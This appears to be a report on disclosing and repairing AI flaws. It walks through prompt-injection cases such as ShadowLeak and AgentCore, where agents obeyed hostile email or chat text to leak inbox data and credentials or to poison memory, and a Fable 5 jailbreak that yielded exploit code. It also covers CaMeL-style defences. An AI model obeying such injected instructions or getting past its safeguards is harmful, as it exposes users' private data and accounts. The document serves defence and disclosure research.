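Deep Research, which OpenAI launched in February 2025, is a ChatGPT agent that searches the web or the user's inbox and writes a detailed report. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* reports that Gabi Nakibly, Zvika Babo and Maor Uziel of the security firm Radware found that an email could make the agent send private information to an attacker when it later went through the inbox.

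The user saw nothing unusual, since an attacker could format the instructions so that only the agent would read them. Radware's *ShadowLeak* adds that the data left from OpenAI's servers. An employer monitoring its own network and computers therefore could not have seen the theft.

Paganini reproduces the researchers' timeline in *ShadowLeak*. The researchers reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a platform that passes such reports to companies, and sent a more reliable variant the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling them, then acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware (2025) disclosed the flaw publicly on 18 September. The repair came about six to eight weeks after the first report, and the formal acknowledgement came after 77 days.

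OpenAI seems to have used the same attack as an example in its March 2026 essay, *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*. The essay prints part of an email attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, and says that it worked 50% of the time in testing. The essay doesn't call the attack ShadowLeak, but the year, the agent and the method all match. The email looks like a routine note from a colleague about a reorganisation. It asks for an employee's details and tells the assistant that it has permission to submit them to an outside system.

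The 50% success rate applies to one request, in which the user asked for research on the day's emails and told the agent to check every source that might help with a new-employee process. That wording made the attacker's request look relevant, and the attack might well have failed more often if the user had asked for something else. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of trials. If there were ten, five successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. Even 19% would be serious, because the attacker only has to send an email.

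OpenAI argues that filters usually miss attacks like this because a filter judging whether a plausible email is malicious has to detect a lie, often without the context it needs. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie, so the worker's employer limits how much the worker can refund.

ChatGPT's corresponding limit is a safeguard called Safe Url, which is meant to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way to do the task. OpenAI says most attacks fail before this point because its safety training makes the agent refuse. OpenAI doesn't say whether Safe Url was the repair it made in August 2025.

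Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* describes a separate flaw, reported in April 2025, in which clicking a link could open ChatGPT and submit the attacker's text as if the user had typed it. OpenAI's repair included a change to Safe Url.

### The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak

After learning of the Amazon researchers' report, the US government restricted Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and covered all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

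Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day, says the government's letter gave no details of its security concern and that officials had so far presented only verbal evidence. The restriction came before Anthropic had any chance to make a repair, which coordinated disclosure would have allowed, and Anthropic had to work out which report had probably caused it.

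Anthropic's account of the finding changed during June. On 12 June it said the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said it had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. On 30 June, after reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

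Anthropic still treated the finding as minor. In its tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. On the severity scale Anthropic drafted afterwards, a jailbreak that gives an attacker no more capability than existing tools gets the lowest rating, regardless of its other scores.

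The same document weakens Anthropic's case somewhat. It lists exploit development as a high-risk activity that Fable 5 should block, and says the company blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By that standard, the safeguards let through something they were supposed to stop, even if the result was of little use to an attacker. The comparison with other models shows how much harm these particular answers could do, but not how far the method could have gone on a harder target. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, but the report it reviewed covered only what Amazon's researchers had tried.

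The repair was the new classifier. Anthropic's figure of over 99% covers only the reported technique, and the company gives no rate for variants. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The repair therefore makes little difference to someone who wants those results. It mainly helps by blocking a method that might have unlocked more dangerous help from Fable 5.

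The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day. The government has said little publicly about the flaw. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* quotes a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". It also describes a letter in which, according to press reports, Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity. Neither statement identifies the tests that satisfied the government.

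Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". This is better than an unchecked repair, such as OpenAI's fix for GPT-5.5, which UK AISI couldn't verify. But the public knows CAISI's verdict only through Anthropic. The verdict also covers the old safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had got past, so it is little evidence of how much the new classifier added.

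The tests by 0DIN and Franco found other ways past Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic expects people to find more.

### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AgentCore is a platform on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers run AI agents. On 8 October 2026, the security firm Zenity Labs published an attack on it that began with a prompt injection in a single chat message. Most of the potential damage, however, came from overly broad permissions, a problem cloud engineers have dealt with for years.

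In *AgentCorruption*, Cornelißen (2026) explains how the attack worked. Each agent runs in its own small virtual machine and has a role that lists what it may do in the customer's AWS account. A service inside the machine gives the agent temporary credentials for that role. Zenity's researchers built a simple agent with a standard tool for making web requests. They asked it in the chat to fetch its credentials and send them to an outside server, and it did. They could then use the credentials from their own computer.

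The default role covered every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, whereas a narrow role would have limited the attacker to controlling one agent. The researchers could download other agents' source code, read their users' private conversations and call internal agents that a company had never meant to expose. They could also obtain stored keys to outside services.

The researchers could even write to other agents' long-term memory, where they planted instructions that made an agent consult an attacker-controlled page before every answer. Unlike stolen credentials, which expire after some hours, a planted memory stays, and the employee who uses the agent has no obvious reason to distrust it.

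Zenity reported the access to credentials and the broad role separately, and AWS handled them at very different speeds.

| Date | Event, according to Zenity |
|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity reports that agents can fetch and leak their credentials |
| 12 January 2026 | Zenity reports the broad default role |
| 14 February | AWS requires a stricter version of the credential service |
| 25 February | AWS says it is working on the cause; the role is unchanged |
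| 12 April | AWS closes the first report as "informative" |
| 22 June | Zenity checks again and finds the role unchanged |
| 29 September | Zenity finds that the role no longer allows calls to other agents, access to private conversations or access to stored secrets |
| 8 October | Zenity publishes the attack |

The stricter credential service arrived 51 days after the first report. It makes theft harder by requiring a program to complete an extra step before it gets any credentials, though an agent that can run arbitrary commands could presumably complete that step too. AWS narrowed the role sometime between 22 June and 29 September, 161 to 260 days after Zenity reported it.

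AWS does not accept that this was a vulnerability. A spokesperson called it "expected and documented behavior". AWS gave a similar answer when Unit 42 found that AgentCore's starter toolkit, which sets up new agents automatically, created roles with broad access across a customer's account. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* dates those findings to 8 April 2026 and quotes AWS's reply that such roles "should never be used in a production system".

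AWS is right that a customer who wrote a narrow role would have avoided most of the damage. But a starter toolkit exists so that people don't have to write roles themselves, and some of them will keep the default once the agent is in use. Two research teams separately found much the same fault, so it wasn't specific to Zenity's test. AWS also eventually narrowed the default role.

Zenity tested the repair in June and found that the worse of the two faults was still there, more than two months after AWS had closed the first report. This kind of repair is fairly easy to verify because a role either includes a permission or it doesn't, so the tester doesn't need the hundreds of attempts it takes to rule out luck with a jailbreak.

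The changes to AgentCore don't stop an agent from obeying a hostile message, and attackers may have other ways to get its credentials. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported two separate flaws in AgentCore's developer software that could let an attacker run commands inside an agent's sandbox and reach AWS credentials. A narrower role limits what an attacker can do with those credentials, however the attacker gets them.

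Ordinary software faults can also give an attacker control of an agent without any injected text. One of the July attacks that Constantin describes used a forged mouse click. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check that a person had made the click, so another browser extension could make it read the user's email. A programmer can fix this by adding the check.

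### The four repairs compared

| Case | Days to repair | What changed | Whether the weakness remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | 90–150 | Microsoft's hosted service; the company didn't specify the part | Yes: Copilot still needs to read strangers' emails alongside private files |
| ChatGPT email attack | About 44–53 | OpenAI's hosted service; the company didn't specify the part | Yes: emails can still mislead the agent |
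| Fable 5 jailbreak | At most 21 | A classifier outside the main model | Yes: other jailbreaks work, though this technique is mostly blocked |
| AgentCore | 51 for access to credentials; 161–260 for the role | The credential service and the permissions | Partly: an agent may still obey a hostile message, but its role now allows much less |

The times aren't fully comparable. For the ChatGPT attack, the range assumes that "early August" means the first ten days of the month. For Fable 5, nobody has published the date of Amazon's discovery, so the count runs from the model's release to the announcement of the repair. Fable 5 was also offline for most of that time, which protected its users from a bad repair but left them without the product. Copilot and ChatGPT stayed in use while their makers knew about the flaws.

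The fastest repair was a new classifier, the kind of patch that Anthropic says it can often release within ten days. The slowest repair shortened a list of permissions and required no research into language models. AWS may have needed time to avoid breaking customers' agents that relied on the old permissions, but it also never agreed that the role was a flaw. Anthropic thought its flaw was minor too, but it couldn't sell the model until the government was satisfied.

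In the two cases where the company has said what it changed, it made the repair outside the main model. AWS's repair took longer than Anthropic's but is probably more durable, because an attacker can't restore a removed permission by rewording a message.

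## Records and surveys: the comparison with software vulnerability management

Software firms often handle flaws in a much less orderly way than in the example of the web shop's search box. Kholoosi, Le and Babar (2026), in *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management*, reviewed 57 studies that collected data directly from people who manage vulnerabilities. The most persistent complaints were about organisation. Teams lacked time and security expertise, nobody was sure who was responsible for a flaw, and the tools were hard to understand or to fit into daily work.

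Software repairs are often slow. Kholoosi and colleagues cite research in which a substantial share of known flaws took more than a year to fix. The public records have also fallen behind. In 2024 the US National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and other details to CVE records, built up a backlog of many thousands of entries.

AI systems that search for flaws add to the queue of repairs. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets out how the company reports flaws in other organisations' software, including those its AI agents find. If a team repairs 20 flaws a month and its new tools report 50, the backlog grows by 30 a month, even if every report is correct. Language models can also propose patches, but somebody still has to take responsibility for the patch, test it and install it, and practitioners already struggle with these steps.

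### What counts as a flaw

Everyone agrees that a visitor to a web shop shouldn't be able to read the whole customer database, but there is less agreement about what users shouldn't be able to do with a model. *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (2026), a study of AI vendors' bounty and disclosure policies, has separate categories for jailbreaking, prompt injection and hallucination, alongside ordinary problems such as faulty authentication. A researcher who finds one of these has to work out whether the vendor wants it reported.

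*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI. Google's bounty programme defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three, and it sends reports of forbidden content to other channels. Microsoft counts an injection only if it has a security impact. An injection that leaks data therefore fits both companies' rules, because a data leak is a familiar kind of harm, but a jailbreak that produces dangerous text fits less easily.

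Gleave says that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, where they have such programmes. Google's reason is that repairs need long-term work across several disciplines. Gleave replies that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The experiments on patches partly support both positions. A developer can quickly block a reported technique and many of its variants, but removing the underlying weakness is much harder. That difficulty explains why Google can't promise a lasting repair, but it is a poor reason to refuse reports.

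Google tells people to use the buttons in its products instead. A user can mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a form about illegal content, but neither has a place to describe the jailbreak method. SpaceXAI offers an email address. Rich Barton-Cooper, who wrote the article with Gleave, used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

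Outside evaluators have had to decide for themselves which model failures count as security vulnerabilities. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* includes universal jailbreaks and the most severe failures involving cyberattacks or biology, which Transluce reports to the developer before publishing. It classes most other problems with a model's behaviour as behavioural flaws. Under the policy, a security vulnerability must also have a specific, feasible fix. This condition suits jailbreaks poorly, because the ones without a fix may be the most dangerous. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows reviewers to raise a jailbreak's rating if it has no fix.

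In 2024, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed a separate disclosure process for AI flaws, with an independent panel to settle disputes. Such a panel could have helped in the AgentCore case, where two security teams considered a behaviour a fault and AWS described it as expected.

### Reproduction and identifiers

A developer who receives a report first tries to reproduce the attack. For software, the developer often needs only the product's name and version. Longpre and colleagues point out that Claude comes in several model families, versions and modes, and that people reach it through Anthropic's website, its API or other companies' products. The developer needs these details, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

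Chance makes jailbreak reports harder to verify. If a jailbreak works in one attempt out of ten, a developer who tries it five times has a 59% chance of seeing only failures, and may reject a valid report. Researchers can reduce this risk by stating how many attempts they made and how many succeeded.

Some prompt injection vulnerabilities have received CVE identifiers. EchoLeak has one, and so does a 2023 flaw in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, in which an injection could make the application run an attacker's code. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, received one in 2025 for a flaw that also let an attacker run code. In each case, the attack caused a familiar kind of security harm in a named product that the vendor could change.

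The number of CVEs is a poor guide to the number of working injections. The CVE Program generally gives separate identifiers to flaws that vendors can fix independently. The simulation template in Gray Swan's contest worked on nine models, so it might count as nine flaws, although an attacker would need to learn only one method. Jailbreaks of hosted models fit the catalogue even less well, because administrators use a CVE to check whether they run an affected version, and customers of a hosted model have no version to check or patch to install.

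### Severity when an attack works only sometimes

CVSS, the usual severity score for software, does not include an attack's success rate. Its closest measure is attack complexity, which is rated either low or high. An injection that works half the time and one that works once in ten thousand attempts could receive the same rating, although an operator would want to treat them very differently. Intigriti, a bounty platform, still considers CVSS the right tool for many security findings in AI products, but not for safety findings, which it thinks need an approach tailored to the customer.

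Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks adds up scores for four components and converts the total into a level from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the result if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but they can't lower it.

The draft accounts for unreliable jailbreaks indirectly, by giving a lower capability gain score to a jailbreak that produces many answers if only an expert can pick out the good ones, since the attacker still has to supply the expertise. This makes sense, but how much unreliability limits attackers depends on how easily they can check an answer. If one answer in 20 is correct, an attacker who wants code that breaks into a program can test each answer against a copy of the program, and will need about 20 attempts on average. Someone who wants instructions for a biological weapon has no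 quick and safe way to test them, so the same success rate is much less useful to them.

Anthropic also measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have scored highly. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak's level can fall even if nobody fixes the jailbreak. The CVSS base score for Log4Shell is still 10 out of 10 because it describes the flaw itself, which is as harmful as ever on an unpatched machine.

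Other companies may adopt something similar. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a CVSS-style rating. It covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, much like Anthropic's draft. A common scale would let governments compare reports from different companies. Developers would still grade the jailbreaks of their own models, which Gleave describes as a problem because they have reason to be lenient. He wants researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert.

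Neither proposal is designed for indirect injection, where a severity score would need to reflect how many people the hostile text can reach, how often it works and what the attacker can make the product do.

### Proving that a repair works

A programmer can confirm a repair to the search box by reading the changed code, but a model's developer usually has to rely on a drop in the attack success rate. That drop can be smaller than the error of the judge that scores the attacks.

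*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of eight open-weight models by MLCommons, an industry and academic group that builds standard tests for AI. The researchers gave the models 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The researchers also compared their automated judge with human labels and found that it rated 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and 37.9% of the safe answers as unsafe.

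These error rates can't apply to the whole test. A judge that flagged 37.9% of safe answers would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% even for a perfectly safe model, and the benchmark reported less than half that. The answers that people labelled were probably harder to judge than the rest, so a developer can't simply use their error rates to correct the result. If a patch lowered the measured rate by a few points, the developer would have difficulty telling whether the model or the judge's mistakes had changed.

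Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations. For example, some models may not have understood the rewritten requests, or a developer may have trained a model to reject any prompt written in the style of known jailbreaks, even a harmless one. A model patched this way would do very well on a test made from known jailbreaks but would have little protection against one in a new style. Testers could detect the patch by checking whether the model also rejects harmless requests written in the known style.

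### Hosted models and open weights

Once a patch exists, hosted models have a clear advantage over ordinary software, which each organisation has to patch itself. When Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers, every customer received the repair at once. But a bad patch also reaches everyone at once. When Anthropic's new classifier raised more false alarms during programming work, customers couldn't keep using the old one while the company improved the new one.

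Open-weight models cannot be patched centrally, which Maple and colleagues list among the reasons for caution in publishing attacks. For injections, the situation resembles ordinary software, because a company that runs an email assistant on an open-weight model is a possible victim and so has good reason to install a safer version. With jailbreaks, the person who would have to install the patch is often the attacker, who will keep the old copy.

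Many attackers may not need a jailbreak. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) tested a range of models with 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer 44% of the time. Every leading closed model did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two did so less than 1% of the time.

One company's patches can achieve only so much, because somebody who wants help writing malware can go to whichever model gives it. By contrast, a criminal who wants a particular shop's customer records has to break into the software that shop uses. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at under $300 each, so anyone those models could help had little reason to spend thousands of dollars jailbreaking Fable 5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore proposes a minimum standard for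 all developers, consisting only of defences that some of them already use. The standard would do little about copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### The case for shared reporting

A researcher who finds an attack that works on several models has to report it to each developer separately. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. The reporting forms differ widely; one has seven fields and another has 53. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Some researchers give up and post the jailbreak on social media.

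FLARE-AI, the system these researchers built, lets a person report a flaw to many recipients with one form. The form requires only six answers and accepts every kind of flaw, and software can read the resulting report automatically. The reporter chooses who receives it, and the system keeps no central copy that attackers could steal. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When it launched in July 2026, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It makes reports easier to send, but recipients still decide whether to act on them.

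Researchers also face legal risk. Testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use, so a tester could lose an account or face a lawsuit. Many software firms offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who look for flaws in good faith and follow the rules. Longpre and colleagues call safe harbours essential. Gleave warns that this protection may not cover jailbreaks if a company excludes them from its programme. A company that narrows its bounty programme to save work may therefore scare off people who would have reported jailbreaks without payment.

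Even the companies that accept jailbreak reports restrict what researchers can say. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and both require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has fixed, unless it consents to publication. It isn't clear whether participants may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing but is much more open. Anyone can submit without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected vendors, and publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. Gleave attributes the difference to the pressure on Anthropic after the US government restricted the model.

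Fear of lawsuits may also discourage developers from responding to jailbreak reports. A written report could later help a victim prove that the company knew about the danger and was negligent. Ignoring a report creates less written evidence, but it leaves the jailbreak unfixed.

### The case against publishing a jailbreak

A published jailbreak gives attackers a method they can copy immediately. In software, coordinated disclosure reduces this danger by delaying publication until there is a patch. But a patch for a jailbreak may block only the reported technique and close variants, so the published text could still help an attacker find a version that works. The jailbreak may also work unchanged on another company's model, or on open-weight copies that nobody can patch.

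MLCommons took this argument seriously in its own work. In June 2026 it published an essay, *The patch model is breaking*, on how evaluators should disclose what they find. Maple and colleagues cite it on the risk that results meant for developers will also show attackers which systems are weak and which attacks work. They treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm that could realistically follow. They published overall grades for each model and average results for each type of harm and attack, but withheld the attack texts, the code and each model's results on particular harms. Authorised auditors can examine the full records.

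Some of these limits are also due to the quality of the evidence. A member organisation suggested that MLCommons publish a model's results on the most sensitive harms only with a margin of error, but the judge's mistakes made a reliable margin impossible. Secrecy also keeps developers from training on the test.

The argument against publication is strongest for the exact text of a jailbreak. Software administrators need some technical detail to decide how urgently to install a patch and to search their logs for past attacks. Customers of a hosted model usually don't need the jailbreak text, since the developer installs the repair and keeps the logs. Other developers need it, but they can receive it privately.

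There is much less reason to hide that a jailbreak existed, how severe it was or how long the repair took. Gleave proposes keeping harmful answers and full prompts secret, while letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or an agreed period. In the longer term, he wants an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected developer and publish statistics on repair times. He models it on CERT/CC, which has coordinated software disclosures since 1988. The clearinghouse would need very good security, because a collection of working jailbreaks would be an attractive target for thieves.

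| Stage | Ordinary software | Attacks on models |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a flaw | Usually a breach of a rule everyone accepts | Depends on the developer's policy; several developers exclude jailbreaks |
| Reproduction | Usually the same result on the same version | Repeated attempts with the same version, settings and product |
| Identifier | A CVE | A CVE for some injections; nothing equivalent in general use for jailbreaks |
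| Severity | CVSS | CVSS for some injections; draft scales for jailbreaks |
| Patch | Can remove the cause | Often blocks only attacks like the reported one, unless it removes a tool or permission |
| Proof of repair | Reading the code and running the exploit again | A lower success rate, subject to chance and the judge's mistakes |
| Distribution | Each operator installs the patch, often late | Immediate for hosted models; optional for open weights |
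| Disclosure | Usually public after an agreed delay | Often confidential; details may help attackers even after a patch |

### Whether flaws run out

Patching individual flaws improves security in the long run if the number of flaws is limited, or if defenders tend to find the same flaws that attackers would have found. Software researchers have studied both possibilities.

Eric Rescorla examined public records of flaws in several operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). If repairs were using up a limited supply of flaws, people should have found fewer in an old version over time. He saw no clear decline, even though he generally chose assumptions that made a decline easier to find. He argued that publishing flaws might then do more harm than good, because each patch removes only one of many flaws, attackers might never have found that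 one, and the announcement helps them attack everyone who hasn't installed the patch.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter got a more encouraging result in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied 15 versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers strongly emphasized security, over seven and a half years, and traced each reported flaw to the version that introduced it. About 62% of the flaws were already present in the first version they studied, and reports of these old flaws became significantly less frequent over time. The decline was slow, though, and half of the old flaws survived for at least 2.6 years after the study began. New code also kept adding flaws, which can hide such a decline in the total count.

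*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined how often outsiders find a flaw that someone else already holds. It used data on more than 200 zero-day exploits, many of them still unknown to the public. On average, 6.9 years passed between a flaw's first discovery and its public disclosure. A quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter took more than nine and a half years. In a typical collection, outsiders found about 5.7% of the flaws within a year. A defender who repairs one flaw therefore seldom removes one that a particular attacker holds. The rate for ordinary flaws could be higher, however, because people who collect exploits may prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find.

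Attacks on models probably behave differently in both respects. The decline that Ozment and Schechter found was in code that stayed in place for years, but retraining can change a whole model, and developers release new versions every few months. Progress made on one version may not fully carry over to the next, as Fable 5.1 appeared to be far more vulnerable to persuasion than Fable 5. AI search may widen this difference, because it could use up the flaws in old, unchanged code much faster than people did, while each new model is a partly new target.

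People who attack models often seem to find the same methods. OpenAI's attacker model and an outside research group discovered fake chain-of-thought attacks at about the same time, and contestants used them too. This overlap matters more to defenders than the total number of working methods. Suppose a model has 10,000 working jailbreak methods and the developer blocks 100 of them. If attackers are equally likely to find any method, only 1% of their discoveries will already be blocked. But if half of all discoveries involve the same 100 easy methods and the developer blocks those, half of the discoveries will already be blocked, even though 9,900 methods still work.

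FAR.AI's and UK AISI's results on GPT-5.6 hint at this second pattern, since known techniques failed while experts still succeeded. UK AISI could test it directly with a study like RAND's. It holds jailbreaks that it found in many companies' models, and it could record how many other people report within a year and how many still work on the next version. If outsiders rediscover half of them, patching reported jailbreaks is worth far more than the software figures suggest, but if they rediscover only one in twenty, most patches will block methods that attackers were unlikely to use.

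## System designs that limit harm from attacks nobody has seen

Patching a reported attack helps most when other attackers would have found the same method. Designers can avoid relying on that overlap by assuming that some attack will get through and restricting what it can do. If an email assistant has no tool for sending mail, no injection, known or new, can make it send any. These restrictions have to be in ordinary code, because a language model can be tricked into misusing the access it has been given.

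### Dropping privileges

David C favours a rule that a model processing a party's text keeps only that party's privileges. Suppose an assistant can search the inbox, send and delete mail, and show text to the user, who tells it to summarise today's email and send the summary to a manager. The assistant starts with the user's privileges because it has read only the user's words. When it opens a message from a stranger, it loses the tools for searching the inbox and for sending and deleting mail, because a stranger may write to the user but may not do those things in the user's name. The assistant can still show the user a summary of what it has read, but the user has to send it to the manager.

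The restriction has to last as long as the stranger's text stays in the prompt, since that text could influence any later action. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the principle to Kenneth Biba's 1977 work on data integrity. In Biba's model, a program that reads untrusted data may no longer change trusted data.

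The rule is simple to state and needs no detector, but it is severe because people want email assistants mainly to act on other people's messages.

### Sources and sinks

Source-sink analysis permits more, because it restricts only dangerous combinations. OpenAI defines a source as a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink as a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The email assistant's sources are incoming messages, attachments and calendar invitations. Its sinks include sending mail, deleting it and opening web addresses. A designer traces each path from a source to a sink and decides whether to allow it, require approval or block it. For example, the assistant might file a stranger's newsletter without asking but need approval to delete anything. Once it has read both the newsletter and a confidential file, it might be blocked from writing to outsiders.

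*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests a rule of this kind in a system called FORGE. The agent may read any file, but the software records which data could have influenced each action and blocks the agent's outgoing email once both untrusted input and sensitive data have reached it. The attack failed in all five trials, while an agent with only a prompt against leaking data leaked it in all five. Five trials are too few to rule out an attack success rate as high as 45%, so the better evidence is the rule itself, which gives the same result however an attacker words the injection.

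Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes a coarser rule, under which an agent may have any two of untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the power to change things or send data out, but never all three. The three together resemble Willison's "lethal trifecta". An agent with only two can still do harm. For example, an agent that reads public web pages and posts from a company's account has no secrets to leak, but an injection could make it post something damaging.

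Microsoft's FIDES gives every piece of data one label for who may read it and another for how far to trust it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent preparing a project summary for a manager. One email tells the agent to forward a message to an attacker. While that email is in the prompt, the agent can't send mail to outside addresses, though a policy could still let it write to the manager. FIDES can also store untrusted text in a variable without showing it to the main model, so the agent keeps its privileges until it has to read the text.

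### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL builds on Willison's (2023) proposal, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, to divide an assistant between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and cannot use tools. The privileged model receives only a name, such as "email-summary-1", for each of the quarantined model's results. It can tell the software to display a result without reading it.

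In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich identify a gap in this design and introduce CaMeL to close it. If the quarantined model looks up Bob's address in meeting notes, a hostile line in the notes can make it return the attacker's address, and the assistant will send the attacker the document meant for Bob. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains CaMeL using the example of a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and remind him about a meeting.

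1. The privileged model reads the request, but no email, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the last email, has the quarantined model find the address, and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which contains no language model, runs the program. It stores the email in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter accepts only text in the form of an email address.
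4. The interpreter tags each value with its origin and with who may read it. The address came from the email, so it gets the email's "untrusted" tag.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the policy. If the user's policy lists the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter asks the user.

If the email contains hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox to an attacker, they fail because the program has no line that forwards anything. Hidden text could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, but the policy check in step 5 would show the user an unfamiliar recipient.

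### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity. Only the user's request and other trusted information determine which tool calls the program can make and in what order. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one. This guarantee covers unknown attacks because it doesn't depend on recognising them. CaMeL also guarantees that the interpreter will enforce the policies, which is useful only if the policies are right.

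An injection can still falsify data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that drafts a reply with access to the user's private notes. An injection can make the quarantined model quote the notes in the reply, which the program then sends if the data isn't tagged. With tags, the software blocks any reply that the notes went into, including legitimate replies when there is no attack.

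Tags can also miss indirect leaks. If a program sends an outsider "yes" when a private note mentions a merger and "no" when it doesn't, the outsider learns something about the note even though neither word comes from it. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working leaks of this general kind, called side channels, in their own system.

The guarantee covers one agent and can fail when several work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated this instruction as data, but the coordinator then put the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and planned the extra email. Their fix passes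 such data between agents separately from the instructions. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with the fix.

### The cost in completed tasks

| Test | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: office, banking and travel tasks | 84% of tasks completed | 77% |
| AssetOpsBench: industrial maintenance, several agents | Baseline | 21.6 points lower on average; 13.4 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 |
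| OSWorld: using a computer through its screen, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Baseline | 57% of baseline in five attempts, 28% in one |
| AgentDyn: open-ended tasks, GPT-4o | 53% of tasks completed | 0% |

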